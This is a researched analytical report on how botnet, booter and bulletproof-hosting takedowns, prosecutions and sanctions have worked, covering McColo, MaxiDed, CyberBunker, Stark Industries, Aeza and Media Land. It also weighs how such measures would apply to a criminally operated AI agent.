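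Canadian police searched the Ottawa home of Kimwolf's alleged operator that day and took several devices, but did not arrest him until 20 May. He was 23 and faced charges in Canada and the United States, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Alleged Kimwolf Botmaster ‘Dort’ Arrested, Charged in U.S. and Canada* (2026). The United States wanted him extradited. Unlike Lumma's main developer, he lived where the police were willing to help.

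Even so, a successor was already spreading. FastNetMon's *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues* (2026) reports that on 18 March, the day before the seizures, researchers at Nokia Deepfield described another botnet that was infecting tens of thousands of Android television boxes and deleting rivals' malware from them. FastNetMon sells DDoS protection and has an interest in saying the danger continues, but competition between botnets also fits what happened after Rapper Bot.

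Attack counts don't clearly show what the March action achieved. Cloudflare (2026), which protects many websites, stopped 935 attacks of more than one terabit per second in the first half of the year. Of these, 805 came in the second quarter and the remaining 130 in the first, so very large attacks increased about sixfold after the takedown. They fell to 251 in the third quarter, and Cloudflare points out that this coincided with the action against the four botnets.

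The timing fits poorly, since the action took place in March and the fall came after June. The spring increase doesn't show that the four botnets had returned, either. Cloudflare attributes much of the first-half surge to reflection attacks, which bounce traffic off other people's servers and don't require millions of hijacked devices. The company counts attacks by size, and neither the rise nor the fall is much evidence of who controls the cameras and television boxes.

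There is better evidence that botnets remained a threat. In August, almost half of the attack traffic that Cloudflare blocked at the network level came from malware it classes with Mirai, the family that includes Aisuru and Kimwolf. Cloudflare also named two new variants. Mirai's source code leaked in 2016, so a newcomer does not have to write a botnet from scratch.

### What makes the effect last

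Removing an operator matters most when nobody else can easily take over the business. After the first wave of booter takedowns, which included several arrests, half the sites never returned. Vu and colleagues can't tell how much the arrests contributed, and they note that arresting one seller may just help competitors. After the arrest of Rapper Bot's alleged operator, Aisuru took over many of the botnet's devices. Leaders who stay free, as those of Emotet and StealC did after the takedowns, can also rebuild the same service.

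How hard it is to rebuild depends on what the police take. A booter that loses its domain still has its software, its means of attack and often a Telegram channel where it can announce a new address. Replacing the domain takes an hour and little money. Emotet lost its infected machines as well as its servers, and its operators had to start again with computers infected by TrickBot. That probably explains much of the difference between two days for booters and ten months for Emotet, although Emotet's operators may also have taken their time.

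By this measure, an AI agent that calls a provider's model is closer to a booter than to Emotet, because its operator can quickly move it to another server. A closed account at the model provider is harder to replace if the provider checks its customers' identities and recognises the operator when he returns. If he can open another account with a new email address, replacing it may be no harder than registering a new domain.

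Infected devices also remain available to the next criminal unless someone repairs them. Security Boulevard's *DOJ Disrupts Botnets, But DDoS Threats Remain, Security Pros Warn* quotes two security specialists who expected the March botnets to return for this reason. Research cited by Vu and colleagues found many machines still infected years after defenders sinkholed the Conficker worm, despite large cleanup campaigns. Television boxes are probably harder to clean than office computers, since their owners rarely update them and may not notice an infection.

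A more recent operation targeted infected devices as well as servers. At the end of August 2026, the security company CrowdStrike and police in several countries sinkholed Sality, a peer-to-peer botnet dating from 2003. American, Bulgarian, Hungarian and Romanian authorities acted against its domains. Shadowserver then worked with internet providers and national response teams to find infected computers and help their owners remove the malware, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. The department published this the day after the action, when it was too early to know how many owners would clean their machines.

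Finally, customers may distrust a service that police have seized, suspecting that the police now run it or have its records. The returning booters lost most of their visitors, and after the second wave their new domains attracted hardly any. But this distrust protected victims only as long as customers avoided the whole market. Customers who distrusted one booter could switch to another, and about a quarter of the internet addresses that contacted seized domains had tried more than one of those domains.

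Distrust would matter even less against an operator without customers, such as a spy with his own botnet or a person running one AI agent for his own purposes.

### What six weeks are worth

A takedown can be useful even if the attacks later return. Suppose, hypothetically, that criminals carry out 45,000 attacks a week and a takedown cuts this by 30% for six weeks before attacks return to their usual level. The takedown prevents 45,000 × 0.30 × 6 = 81,000 attacks, or about 3.5% of the 2.34 million that would otherwise have occurred that year.

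The benefit is smaller if criminals postponed some of those attacks. If attacks ran 10% above normal for the next six weeks, 27,000 of the 81,000 would come back, leaving 54,000 prevented. Repeating the takedown every three months would prevent 324,000 attacks in a year if each one worked as well as the first and criminals postponed nothing, but the second booter wave gives little reason to expect that.

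Timing can make a short interruption more valuable. Police often act against booters before Christmas, when more people are playing online games and attacks usually increase. A school that avoids an attack during exam week benefits even if the booter returns in January.

This argument is stronger for attacks that take time to finish. If an AI agent has stolen a hospital's passwords and is moving towards the patient records, stopping it for two days may give the hospital time to change the passwords and fix the flaw that let it in. The operator could restart the agent on the third day, but it would then have to break in again.

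## McColo, MaxiDed and CyberBunker: bulletproof hosts that could be reached

An operator who has lost a server needs another, preferably from a bulletproof host, which won't shut it down at the first complaint. Companies or police who were willing to act could reach three well-documented ones. McColo had its servers in California, CyberBunker was in Germany, and Dutch and Thai police arrested two men who allegedly ran MaxiDed. But closing a host took anywhere from a day to several years, depending on who did it and how.

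### Reselling ordinary servers

Early bulletproof hosts such as McColo ran their own networks and held their own blocks of IP addresses. This made them fairly easy to recognise, because so much abuse came from addresses under one name. *CyberBunker 2.0* (2021) mentions another sign in internet routing data. These hosts often change upstream carriers, for instance when a carrier ends the contract after complaints.

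Many later bulletproof hosts own no servers or data centres. Trend Micro's *The Hacker Infrastructure and Underground Hosting* explains that they resell capacity from other providers. The abuse appears under an ordinary hosting company's name, mixed with the traffic of its honest customers. Other hosts rent out hacked machines. The owners can reclaim these at any time, so criminals rent them mostly for short jobs such as sending spam.

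MaxiDed left even the reselling to others. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) analysed the records that police seized from it in May 2018, which covered more than seven years. Police had also wiretapped the company's customer database for over two years, and the intercepts matched the seized records, so the operators probably hadn't falsified them.

MaxiDed was a company registered in Dominica, in the Caribbean, and had no IP addresses of its own. It ran a marketplace where 14 outside merchants offered servers that belonged to legitimate hosting companies. Many merchants copied offers from those companies' auction pages and added a markup. MaxiDed sold the servers under its own name, dealt with the customers and kept 20% of each sale. Merchants could wait until a customer had paid before renting the server.

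For each offer, the merchant ticked which of 12 kinds of abuse the customer could commit. MaxiDed did not list botnet command servers publicly, but its staff suggested several offers when a researcher asked for one in the website's live chat. According to the records, one customer asked for a fresh installation because he had been running a command server and DDoS malware, which might have caused complaints. The administrator had the machine ready again within minutes. Another customer had to pay a $300 "abuse fee" before MaxiDed would switch his suspended server back on.

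Prices rose with the risk, as these figures from Noroozian and colleagues show:

| Riskiest use allowed | Median monthly price | Median rental period | Shut down early |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abuse | $50 | 91 days | 16% |
| File sharing, pirated or adult content | $67 | 92 days | 18% |
| Chained VPNs, file-sharing servers | $55 | 90 days | 23% |
| Link spam, counterfeit medicines, gambling | $108 | 61 days | 20% |
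| Scanning the internet for targets | $164 | 46 days | 15% |
| Forging sender addresses, as in many DDoS attacks | $174 | 31 days | 19% |

The table mixes physical and virtual servers. For servers of the same type, permission to commit abuse added only 40–54% to the median price, a much smaller markup than people had assumed.

MaxiDed gave no refund when the hosting company behind a server shut it down early. Customers with risky plans therefore rented for shorter periods and treated servers as disposable. When they lost a server for forging addresses, they lost a median of six days of use. Noroozian and colleagues argue that "bulletproof" is the wrong word for this business, since MaxiDed did little to protect any one server and mainly made it cheap to rent another.

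Disposable servers would also suit an AI agent that calls a provider's model, but not one that runs on a large self-hosted model, which is much harder to move.

### Where MaxiDed was vulnerable

Cutting off MaxiDed's main suppliers might not have stopped it from reselling servers. Its merchants had used 394 hosting companies, 15 of which supplied half the abuse-tolerant servers it sold. Persuading those 15 to refuse would have been feasible, but the merchants could have moved to the hundreds of others. They also had far more supply than they needed, since customers bought only about a fifth of the packages that allowed abuse.

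The suppliers would have had trouble finding the servers, too. Noroozian and colleagues checked the public registration records for a sample of MaxiDed's servers at 22 reputable companies. In 76% of cases, the records did not show that the company had passed the address on to anyone, and none of the records in the sample named MaxiDed. Blacklists did not help much either. MaxiDed's customers used 985 IP addresses in 2016, and none of the lists with data for that year flagged more than 85 of them.

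Two merchants accounted for 70% of MaxiDed's sales of abuse-tolerant packages, so stopping them would have hurt its business. But outsiders couldn't see that they existed, and the takedown probably left them free to sell through another marketplace. Payments were a better target in the early years, when much of the money came through the payment service WebMoney. By the end, MaxiDed also accepted Bitcoin and several other cryptocurrencies.

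MaxiDed's finances were surprisingly weak. From 2011 to 2018 it took in $3.4 million and paid $3.1 million to merchants and hosting companies. That left about $280,000 over more than seven years, before wages and offices, and the company lost money in the last two. Without higher prices, a 9% increase in those payments would have wiped out the $280,000. Noroozian and colleagues conclude that even a modest rise in costs might make such a business unsustainable.

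This is plausible for a host that depends on its hosting income, but MaxiDed didn't. Its operators also ran DepFile, a file-sharing site that was a major hub for child sexual abuse material. DepFile rented its servers through MaxiDed, left about $400,000 in bills unpaid and made $4.4 million in profit. The owners could therefore have kept MaxiDed going at a loss as a source of cheap servers. That left seizing the marketplace and arresting its operators, which is what the police did. The researchers concede that such operations are hard to repeat. They add that MaxiDed advertised openly on the web, and that a credible threat of prosecution would at least force a host like it to spend money on hiding.

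### McColo: offline in a day

McColo rented servers in San Jose to people who ran fake pharmacies, distributed images of child abuse and controlled botnets. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) reports that complaints to the company had achieved nothing. eWeek's *Notorious Spam-Linked Web Hosting Service Goes Offline* (2008) reports that the *Washington Post*'s security blog spent four months studying the company. On 10 November 2008 the newspaper sent its findings to McColo's carriers, according to Dark Reading's *Hosting King Of Spam And Botnets Shut Down, For Now*. By the end of the next day, the two main carriers, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, had disconnected McColo.

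They did so without a court order, since they were ending a service to their own customer. Much of the evidence came from security researchers, including the company SecureWorks and the group HostExploit, and some of it was not new. Datamation's *McColo and the Difficulty of Fighting Spam* points out that specialists had been talking about McColo for some time, and that it had apparently stalled its carriers until the press took an interest. The publicity seems to have mattered at least as much as the evidence. If so, carriers may act overnight on a case that a newspaper is about to report but ignore an equally bad one that gets no coverage.

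The disconnection cut six large botnets off from their command servers. One security firm found that spam fell by nearly two-thirds worldwide, and the email security company IronPort estimated a drop of up to 75%, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *Silicon Valley Spam-Slinger Knocked out Cold*.

Clayton checked these claims against seven weeks of records from a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Ordinary email stayed fairly steady, at 1.1 to 1.6 million messages on most weekdays, while spam dropped sharply from the day of the disconnection. The provider also rejected messages to addresses that did not exist, which spammers send in bulk because they guess addresses. It rejected 900,000 of these on some days before the disconnection and about 50,000 a day afterwards. The records cover only one provider and end on 24 November, but they are good evidence that the immediate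 fall in spam was real.

McColo nearly undid its disconnection within days. On Saturday 15 November it found a reseller that connected it to Telia, a European carrier with equipment in San Jose. Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spammers, saw the infected machines start sending spam again. Telia cancelled the connection after a few hours. So a disconnection works only if other carriers also refuse the host. They are more likely to do so when the case is in the news.

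The spam came back. In a paper for a July 2009 conference, Clayton called the reduction temporary and cited a Google report from that March, so the recovery had evidently begun within about five months. The carriers had done nothing about the infected computers or the people who controlled them. Rustock, one of the botnets that researchers had traced to McColo, was still so large in 2011 that Microsoft seized its servers.

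Carriers could not have disconnected MaxiDed in the same way, because it had no network of its own. They would have had to cut off the hosting companies that supplied it, along with all those companies' honest customers.

### CyberBunker: a raid after six years

CyberBunker did have its own data centre. Its founder opened the first around 2000 in a former NATO bunker in the Netherlands. After a fire there led to the discovery of an ecstasy laboratory, the Dutch police became interested in him, so he decided to move to Germany. In June 2013 a foundation he chaired bought another bunker from the German state, with five underground floors on 13 hectares of land.

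According to Germany's highest criminal court, the BGH (2023), CyberBunker would host anything except child pornography and terrorism, and promised customers a "stay online policy, no matter what". They could order by email without giving a name, and they paid more than 90% of the rent in bitcoin. Most of the IP addresses were registered to a Dutch letterbox company, so police who asked who hosted a site got the wrong answer.

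The group left about 80% of abuse complaints unread. When it replied, it used false names and promised that the abuse would stop, then assured the customer that it would try to keep him online. It also offered him a new IP address or, for a fee, a "stealth service" to hide the address he was using. The founder told staff to ignore police requests for information or answer them late. After one request, he destroyed a customer's hard disk.

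The group was more afraid of its upstream carrier. The few times it shut down a server after repeated complaints, it did so because the carrier might otherwise have blocked its addresses or disconnected the whole bunker. This may be why, when the founder read in December 2016 that a customer was controlling a botnet from his servers, he switched them off at once.

Police raided the bunker on 26 September 2019, more than six years after the purchase, and closed the data centre. They had been asking about individual customers long before that. By the end of October 2017, the operators had read a police request about two websites that sold drugs. The regional court in Trier convicted eight people in December 2021 and sentenced the founder to five years and nine months in prison. Six others received sentences ranging from two years and four months to four years and three months, and the last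 received a one-year suspended sentence. The Federal Court of Justice (BGH) upheld the convictions in September 2023.

It also made the business harder to restart. The Trier court had confiscated the site but refused to confiscate much of the equipment, partly because nobody could link each item to a particular crime. The BGH ruled that this link was unnecessary because all of the data centre's equipment had served the criminal organisation, and it sent the question of confiscating the equipment back to Trier.

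### Why the courts convicted them of one crime and not the other

The prosecutors had also charged the operators with aiding their customers' crimes. People had committed more than 240,000 offences through three platforms and two websites that CyberBunker hosted. Almost all of these were drug sales, worth about €41 million, on a single marketplace. The courts acquitted all eight defendants of aiding any of the offences.

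Under German law, someone who aids a crime must mean to help and must recognise the crime's essential features, including what kind of wrong it is, though not its details. The operators assumed that many of their customers were breaking the law, and they did not care. They could have looked at the servers, but the court found no evidence that they ever had. Six of them learned about the large drug marketplace only in May 2019, after the authorities had seized a server and the sales in the indictment were over. Learning about a crime afterwards does not turn earlier help into aiding. The BGH refused to lower the standard for internet crime and left any such change to parliament.

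The conviction for belonging to a criminal organisation rested on the promise to keep customers online. The group planned to keep hosting even after a complaint or a police request had revealed a specific crime, and hosting with that knowledge counts as aiding. A member can be convicted without having aided a particular crime himself, as long as he took part knowing, or accepting, that such crimes were an essential part of the group's purpose.

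The conviction was only for membership of the organisation. Prosecutors had also charged some of the defendants with founding it, but the Trier court held that the founder had already done so in the Netherlands, before the period covered by the indictment.

German law, following an EU directive, normally exempts hosts from liability for content they don't know about. The BGH ruled that this exemption covers only hosts that store data neutrally, and that CyberBunker had lost it by also selling concealment and protection from the police.

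The BGH rejected the Trier court's calculation that 83.86% of customers used their servers for crime. The Trier judges had derived the figure from the share of seized servers with criminal content, but some customers rented several servers, and some servers held several customers' sites. The BGH still accepted that criminals had used the great majority of the rented space.

The ruling is less useful against other kinds of host. Under German law, a criminal organisation must have more than two members with a common interest beyond their own profit, so one person renting out servers does not qualify. In an unrelated case in December 2025, the BGH (2025) also required a recognisable, fixed structure in which members have obligations to each other. Prosecutors would struggle to show this for the independent merchants who supplied MaxiDed. Germany has had a separate offence of running a criminal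 trading platform online since October 2021, but it would not obviously cover a host whose customer runs a botnet or an AI agent that trades nothing.

A detailed complaint can still change a host's legal position. Suppose a hospital tells a German host that an AI agent on a particular server is breaking into the hospital's network. If the host reads the complaint and keeps the server running, it can no longer argue that it only suspected some customer of some crime. This depends on the host reading the complaint, and CyberBunker left most of its post unopened.

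### A day or several years

McColo's carriers cut it off in about a day, and nobody had to prove what McColo knew. But the carriers held no hearing, and a host cut off by mistake may have nobody to appeal to except another carrier. Any honest customers of McColo lost their connections along with the spammers.

CyberBunker's operators had a trial, an appeal and a reasoned judgment that corrected mistakes on both sides. The BGH's final ruling came ten years after the bunker was bought. The servers were off for the last four of those years, so that part of the delay did not affect victims. The harmful delay came before the raid, when the data centre kept running even though police already knew it had criminal customers.

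A court can act much faster if it only has to decide whether a system should stop for now. In the Amadey case, a Miami judge granted a restraining order the day after Microsoft filed for it. McColo was in California, so a judge could have made a similar order against it and heard its side within two weeks. This would have taken at most a few days longer than the carriers did, and it would have been fairer. But it would have required someone with a legal claim and the money to bring it, and Microsoft didn't bring its first civil case against a botnet until more than a year later.

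### Hosts that refuse on principle

Some hosts have good reasons to refuse takedown demands. Anyone can send a complaint, and it may be mistaken or come from a company or government that wants to silence a critic. A host that complies with every complaint lets complainants decide what stays online. A journalist with powerful enemies may need a host that insists on a court order.

CyberBunker made this argument for itself, offering protection from government interference to controversial customers who had trouble finding a host. The BGH accepted that the operators partly believed in this, and that the founder let in only people who shared the aim of an internet beyond state control. But the court used the shared belief against them, as evidence that they had a common interest beyond making money. The operators banned child pornography, but because they never checked what was on the servers,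 some customers distributed it anyway.

MaxiDed's appeal to free expression was hollow. One advertisement, for a server in Saudi Arabia, promised "more freedom of content and speech". It allowed pornography and a tool for posting link spam but prohibited "anti-government sites".

The CyberBunker judgment offers a reasonable way to distinguish a principled host from a criminal one. The court looked at what CyberBunker did beyond ordinary hosting, which was to hide where its servers were, lie to people who complained, destroy evidence and keep serving customers after learning of specific crimes. Refusing a complaint, taking anonymous customers or failing to monitor what they store is not enough to make a host criminal. A host that believes in free expression can refuse a demand under its own name, explain why, and obey a court that rules against it.

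A carrier can't question witnesses or search a host's files, so it has to judge the host by what it can observe from outside. It could send the host a short list of command servers, with the evidence for each and a deadline of a day or two. If the host switches them off or gives a specific reason for thinking the evidence is wrong, the carrier should keep the host connected. If the same command servers reappear at the host's other addresses, as CyberBunker offered to arrange for its customers, the carrier has a good reason to end the contract.

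This test works best for systems that attack other computers, such as a botnet's command server or an AI agent breaking into a hospital's network, because shutting them down removes no opinion that anyone needs to protect. If an agent has instead published accusations against somebody, the host may be right to leave them online until a court has decided whether they are true.

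## Stark Industries, Aeza and Media Land: hosts that outlast sanctions

McColo and CyberBunker were in countries where companies or police eventually acted against them. Aeza and Media Land are based in St Petersburg, where American courts and German police have no power to shut down servers. Foreign governments can freeze such a host's assets outside Russia and forbid their own companies to deal with it, and networks can refuse its traffic. Police can also act against its suppliers in other countries, as the Dutch did in 2026 when they seized more than 800 servers linked to another host, Stark Industries.

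### Whom Russia leaves alone

Russia does not extradite its citizens and rarely helps Western police with cybercrime, but it does act against criminal hosts when their customers harm Russians. In spring 2025, Russian police arrested leaders of Aeza on suspicion of helping BlackSprut, an online drug market that sells in Russia. Aeza's customers also allegedly included ransomware gangs and the operators of password stealers such as Lumma, according to The Record's *US, allies sanction Russian bulletproof hosting services for ransomware support*. The Russian case is not known to have covered any of these other customers.

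Foreign victims put little pressure on the Russian government, and some of the attackers serve its interests. NoName057(16), a pro-Russian group that floods European government websites with traffic, used Stark's network heavily. A government that approves of such attacks has little reason to shut down the host the attackers use.

Russia's tolerance also depends on diplomacy. In January 2022 the Russian security service FSB arrested alleged members of the ransomware gang REvil and said it had acted at Washington's request. Russia invaded Ukraine six weeks later, and that cooperation soon ended. So neither Russian hosts nor foreign police can rely on the Russian authorities for help. If an AI agent were attacking hospitals abroad from a server in St Petersburg, the authorities would probably be more likely to act on a complaint if the agent were also stealing from Russian banks.

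### What a sanction requires of suppliers

A government sanctions a host by adding it to a list. The listing restricts how people and companies can deal with the host, but only if they are subject to that government's law. It does not order anyone to switch off the host's servers.

An American sanctions listing freezes the host's assets in the United States and bans transactions with it unless the government grants a licence, as the law firm Lupicinio's *International Sanctions · November 2025* (2025) explains. The ban covers services, so an American carrier has to stop selling the host a connection.

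Under an EU listing, companies must freeze any funds and "economic resources" that the host owns or controls, and must not make any available to it, directly or indirectly. Economic resources are assets other than money that someone could use to obtain money, goods or services. A rented server fits this definition fairly well. An internet connection is a less certain fit because it is a service rather than an asset.

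| Supplier | What a listing requires | What it does not require |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of IP addresses | Freeze the host's addresses, so that it cannot transfer them or get more | Delete the registration or make the addresses stop working |
| Carrier | Stop selling the host a connection (clear under American law, less so under EU law) | Drop the host's traffic when it arrives through another network |
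| Data centre | Stop renting the host servers or space for them | Switch off other customers who might have dealings with the host |

The registry in these cases is RIPE NCC, an association in Amsterdam that distributes IP addresses in Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia. It must follow EU sanctions and treats addresses as economic resources, so it freezes those registered to sanctioned holders. A frozen address still works, because each carrier decides for itself which routes to accept.

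A host can't escape a sanctions listing just by changing its name. The restrictions normally extend to companies that a listed person controls or majority-owns, but a supplier has to find out who is behind a company. EU law protects a supplier that did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that it was helping a listed person.

Suppliers outside the country that imposed the sanctions may keep serving a sanctioned host, though possibly at some risk. *Cyber-related Designations; CAATSA*, the 1 July 2025 list from the American sanctions office OFAC, marks Aeza's leaders as carrying a "secondary sanctions risk", which means that foreigners who do significant business with them could face American sanctions too.

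Governments could also require internet providers to block traffic from sanctioned hosts. The EU imposed a similar duty in 2022 when it banned the Russian broadcaster RT and expressly prohibited internet providers from helping to transmit its content. The listings of hosts did not include such a duty.

### Stark Industries changes its name

Stark Industries Solutions was a British company founded on 10 February 2022, two weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. It was mainly a brand under which resellers could offer the services of PQ.Hosting, run by two Moldovan brothers, Ivan and Iurie Neculiti. On 20 May 2025 the EU sanctioned Stark and both brothers for enabling Russian state-backed cyberattacks and disinformation. *One Step Ahead* (2025), a study by Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence, used public registration records to work out what Stark did before and after the sanctions.

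| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 13 March | UFO Hosting, a new Russian company, registers with RIPE NCC |
| 13 April | Most of the address blocks that UFO Hosting takes over from Stark change hands |
| 8 May | Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty reports, from a leaked EU document, that the EU plans to list the brothers |
| 13 May | PQ Hosting Plus, a Moldovan company, registers with RIPE NCC |
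| 16 May | Recorded Future sees that Stark's network number now belongs to PQ Hosting Plus |
| 20 May | The EU sanctions take effect |
| 29 May | PQ.Hosting renames itself THE.Hosting, and address blocks start moving to WorkTitans, a Dutch company |
| 24 June | WorkTitans has a network number of its own |

The leak gave the brothers 12 days' notice, but Stark had started moving addresses almost a month earlier. Recorded Future thinks that by April the brothers may already have expected sanctions. By the time the EU acted, a company not on its sanctions list held the network number.

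Recorded Future blames RIPE NCC for not intervening and the EU for leaving PQ.Hosting off its sanctions list. (KrebsOnSecurity reported that the EU had also listed PQ.Hosting, but the entries that Recorded Future reproduces cover only Stark and the brothers.) The criticism of the EU is stronger. RIPE NCC had no sanction to enforce until 20 May. After that, a freeze should have stopped the transfers to WorkTitans if the brothers still controlled PQ Hosting Plus. But RIPE NCC would have had to establish who controlled a week-old company in Moldova. If the EU had listed PQ.Hosting and its affiliates by name, the registry could have just checked the list.

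WorkTitans posed as a recruitment firm, but the vacancy search on its website did not work. The same email address appeared in the registration records of PQ Hosting Plus, UFO Hosting and WorkTitans, and Recorded Future traced it to a Russian network operator. Stark had also previously used many of the same IP address blocks.

Recorded Future found that most of the infrastructure could still be attributed to Stark. It called the sanctions "largely ineffective" because the servers stayed online and customers noticed little disruption. Both findings are convincing for the summer of 2025. But investigators who wanted to enforce the sanctions could still trace the infrastructure easily.

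Later traffic data support this account. GreyNoise, a company that records scanning and attacks across the internet, saw malicious activity move from Stark's old network number to the WorkTitans number between August and November 2025. The old number was busiest from mid-August to mid-September and nearly inactive by 10 November. Other networks therefore kept carrying its traffic for almost six months after the sanctions.

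GreyNoise had linked 35 VPN services to the old number. It found 24 of them on the new number as well, along with nine other services. The remaining 11 had not followed. The host seems to have lost some customers and replaced most of them.

### A Dutch supplier

Stark's servers still needed data centres and a connection to the rest of the internet. One of its two main connections was through MIRhosting, a Dutch provider that the EU had not sanctioned. KrebsOnSecurity had reported this connection in May 2024, a year before the EU sanctioned Stark. KrebsOnSecurity's *Netherlands Seizes 800 Servers, Arrests 2 for Aiding Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the registration of WorkTitans' network number listed ten networks it could exchange traffic with, but that in practice it connected only through MIRhosting.

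On 18 May 2026, almost a year after the EU listing, the Dutch financial crime agency FIOD arrested the two men behind WorkTitans and MIRhosting. It searched three business premises and two data centres and seized more than 800 servers. Help Net Security's *Authorities seize 800 servers used for cyberattacks and disinformation* (2026) reports that investigators regard WorkTitans as a front for the sanctioned parties and believe MIRhosting kept WorkTitans' servers online. Police released both men after questioning, but they remain suspects, according to CNews' *Власти Нидерландов конфисковали 800 серверов у компании с предположительно российскими корнями* (2026).

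The suspected offence is making economic resources available to sanctioned parties, in breach of the Dutch Sanctions Act of 1977, as the law firm Willkie's *Dutch authorities arrest two men suspected of violating Russia sanctions* (2026) explains. This should be easier to prove than aiding customers' crimes, the charge on which German courts acquitted CyberBunker's operators. Prosecutors have to show that servers or connections reached a listed person, perhaps through a front company, and that the suspects knew or should have known this, but they don't have to connect the suspects to any particular cyberattack.

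MIRhosting's founder denies evading sanctions. He told KrebsOnSecurity that the hardware and customers had passed to WorkTitans before the sanctions of 20 May. Recorded Future found that the first IP addresses moved to WorkTitans nine days after the sanctions, although the hardware could have changed hands earlier. A genuine sale before 20 May might well have been lawful. But if the Neculiti brothers still controlled or profited from the business, an earlier sale would not excuse supplying it after that date.

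The Record's *Dutch authorities arrest men suspected of providing infrastructure for Russian cyber operations* (2026) also reports MIRhosting's defence that it gave WorkTitans only server space, power and a connection, through another company's data centre, and could not see customers' data. This may help to show what MIRhosting did not know. But no court has yet ruled on whether space, power and connectivity are themselves economic resources. If one finds that they are, other European data centres and carriers will have a strong reason to check who is behind a new hosting company.

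During the year between the listing and the raid, the servers could still be used for attacks. The newspaper de Volkskrant reviewed data showing that WorkTitans and MIRhosting were the networks most used in pro-Russian attacks on Danish government bodies in the week of the November 2025 local elections. MIRhosting says it saw no unusual traffic that week and had received no complaints.

The seizure also hurt customers, some of them presumably honest, who had less warning of the raid than the Neculiti brothers had of the sanctions. Immediately afterwards, THE.Hosting told customers that it could not recover the data on their servers.

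### Aeza and Hypercore

The United States sanctioned Aeza, four of its leaders and two affiliated companies on 1 July 2025 (US Treasury, *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft*). Although no leak like the one in Stark's case is publicly known, within weeks Aeza was moving IP addresses to a new network number that belonged to Hypercore, a company registered in Britain.

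The United States and Britain listed Hypercore on 19 November and described it as Aeza's front company. This came 141 days after the first listing, far longer than a host needs to get a new network number. A few weeks' surprise is therefore of little use if the next listing takes more than four months.

Britain did not sanction Aeza itself until November, as Willkie (2025) notes. Until then, British companies could supply Aeza without breaching British sanctions, even when Aeza used its own name, though the American listing may have discouraged some. The November listings also named Aeza's new director and front companies in Serbia and Uzbekistan.

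Aeza was still connected in 2026. In September, *Немецкий политик оказался владельцем сербской фирмы, помогавшей Aeza Group обходить санкции* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, reported that the Serbian firm, Smart Digital Ideas, had served as an intermediary for Aeza's IP addresses and that a German politician owned it. If this is correct, German authorities may be able to investigate someone in their own jurisdiction, much as the Dutch did.

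In October, the investigation *Sanctioned, Still Connected* by Qurium, a foundation that hosts and protects news websites, traced Aeza's infrastructure to companies with new names. Antipov (2026) reports in *Семь бед — один ребрендинг* that the number of addresses had grown from 6,400 to 137,000 in four years.

The finding shows that Aeza could still get addresses on a large scale more than a year after the American listing. Most of the growth may have come before sanctions, though, because the four years include almost three before the first listing. A host can also lease far more addresses than its paying customers use, so the growth doesn't show that Aeza has thrived under sanctions.

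### Media Land

Also on 19 November 2025, the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Media Land. The three governments said it sold servers, domains and addresses to customers including the ransomware groups LockBit, BlackSuit and Play. AP's *New sanctions target Russian web hosting service over suspected ransomware operations* (2025) reports that the United States also sanctioned three of Media Land's leaders and three affiliated companies. By acting together, the three countries avoided a gap like the one that had left British companies free to deal with Aeza for months.

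Media Land may nevertheless have been harder to hurt. Its sanctioned sister companies, ML Cloud and Data Center Kirishi, provided technical infrastructure, so it probably relied less than Stark on renting servers in the EU. It still needs carriers to reach victims abroad, but a carrier in Russia can sell it a connection without breaking Russian law.

There is less public evidence of what Media Land was doing in 2026. In August, the security company Intel 471 still counted Media Land's general director, known on criminal forums as Yalishanda, among the long-standing providers of bulletproof hosting (*A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge*, 2026). That suggests he was still in the business, but it doesn't show how many customers he had kept.

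### Refusing the traffic

CISA and its foreign partners published guidance on bulletproof hosts alongside the November sanctions. The guidance advises internet providers and other organisations to keep a list of addresses and network numbers they are highly confident are malicious, and to filter traffic from them. They should review the list regularly with automated tools and share what they learn. Providers should also tell customers about the filters and let them opt out. Before leasing infrastructure to anyone, they should verify the customer's identity.

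The agencies warn that filters can also block innocent customers, because bulletproof hosts mix their servers with legitimate infrastructure. They therefore recommend deciding case by case whether to block single addresses, address ranges or whole networks.

Stark's moves show how hard this choice is. A filter on its old network number would have missed the servers that moved to UFO Hosting in April and those that later moved to the WorkTitans number. A filter on the address blocks would have worked for longer, because many blocks kept their addresses when they changed owners. In August 2025 the WorkTitans number announced 4,608 IPv4 addresses, in 18 blocks of 256. Most organisations could easily have blocked them, but doing so would have cut off every honest customer who rented one. Filtering by country would not have helped, because the registration records placed these blocks in Latvia,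 Portugal and Bosnia and Herzegovina.

CISA hopes that widespread filtering will push criminals towards ordinary hosts, which respond to complaints. This could work if enough networks take part. A single organisation's filter protects only that organisation. The server keeps running and can attack others. An attacker can also route traffic through a VPN or a hijacked home device, so the victim never sees the host's address.

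The same limits apply to an AI agent. If a hospital blocked the host's addresses, the agent could come back through somebody's television box. If the agent calls an American company's model from a server at a sanctioned host, the company may refuse requests from that host's addresses. The sanction doesn't require it to, because the agent's operator is only a customer of the host and isn't on the sanctions list.

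### Whether sanctions raise the hosts' costs

Sanctions did not quickly stop Stark or Aeza, which both stayed online after they were listed. Sanctions may still make the business more expensive, since the host has to set up companies and find new suppliers. Nervous customers may also leave. MaxiDed's thin margins suggest that even modest costs could matter to some hosts.

But a host can pass such costs on to its customers. Virtualine, whose network German police later linked to the rebuilt StealC servers, began selling an "additional protection plan" in March 2026. It promised that if police sent a request about a customer, it would move the customer's server to an unrelated shell company and switch it back on. Help Net Security's *FBI seizes Virtualine, bulletproof hosting provider that promised to shield criminals* (2026) adds that after the FBI took its domain in October, Virtualine boasted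 that it could rebrand in a day or less.

The same article has better evidence of pressure on the market. The security company Silent Push counted 50 bulletproof hosts that had lost their network numbers in the previous 12 months, almost one a week. That is a lot of disruption, though sanctions may have caused little of it. The count would be much more useful if it included how many of the 50 closed for good.

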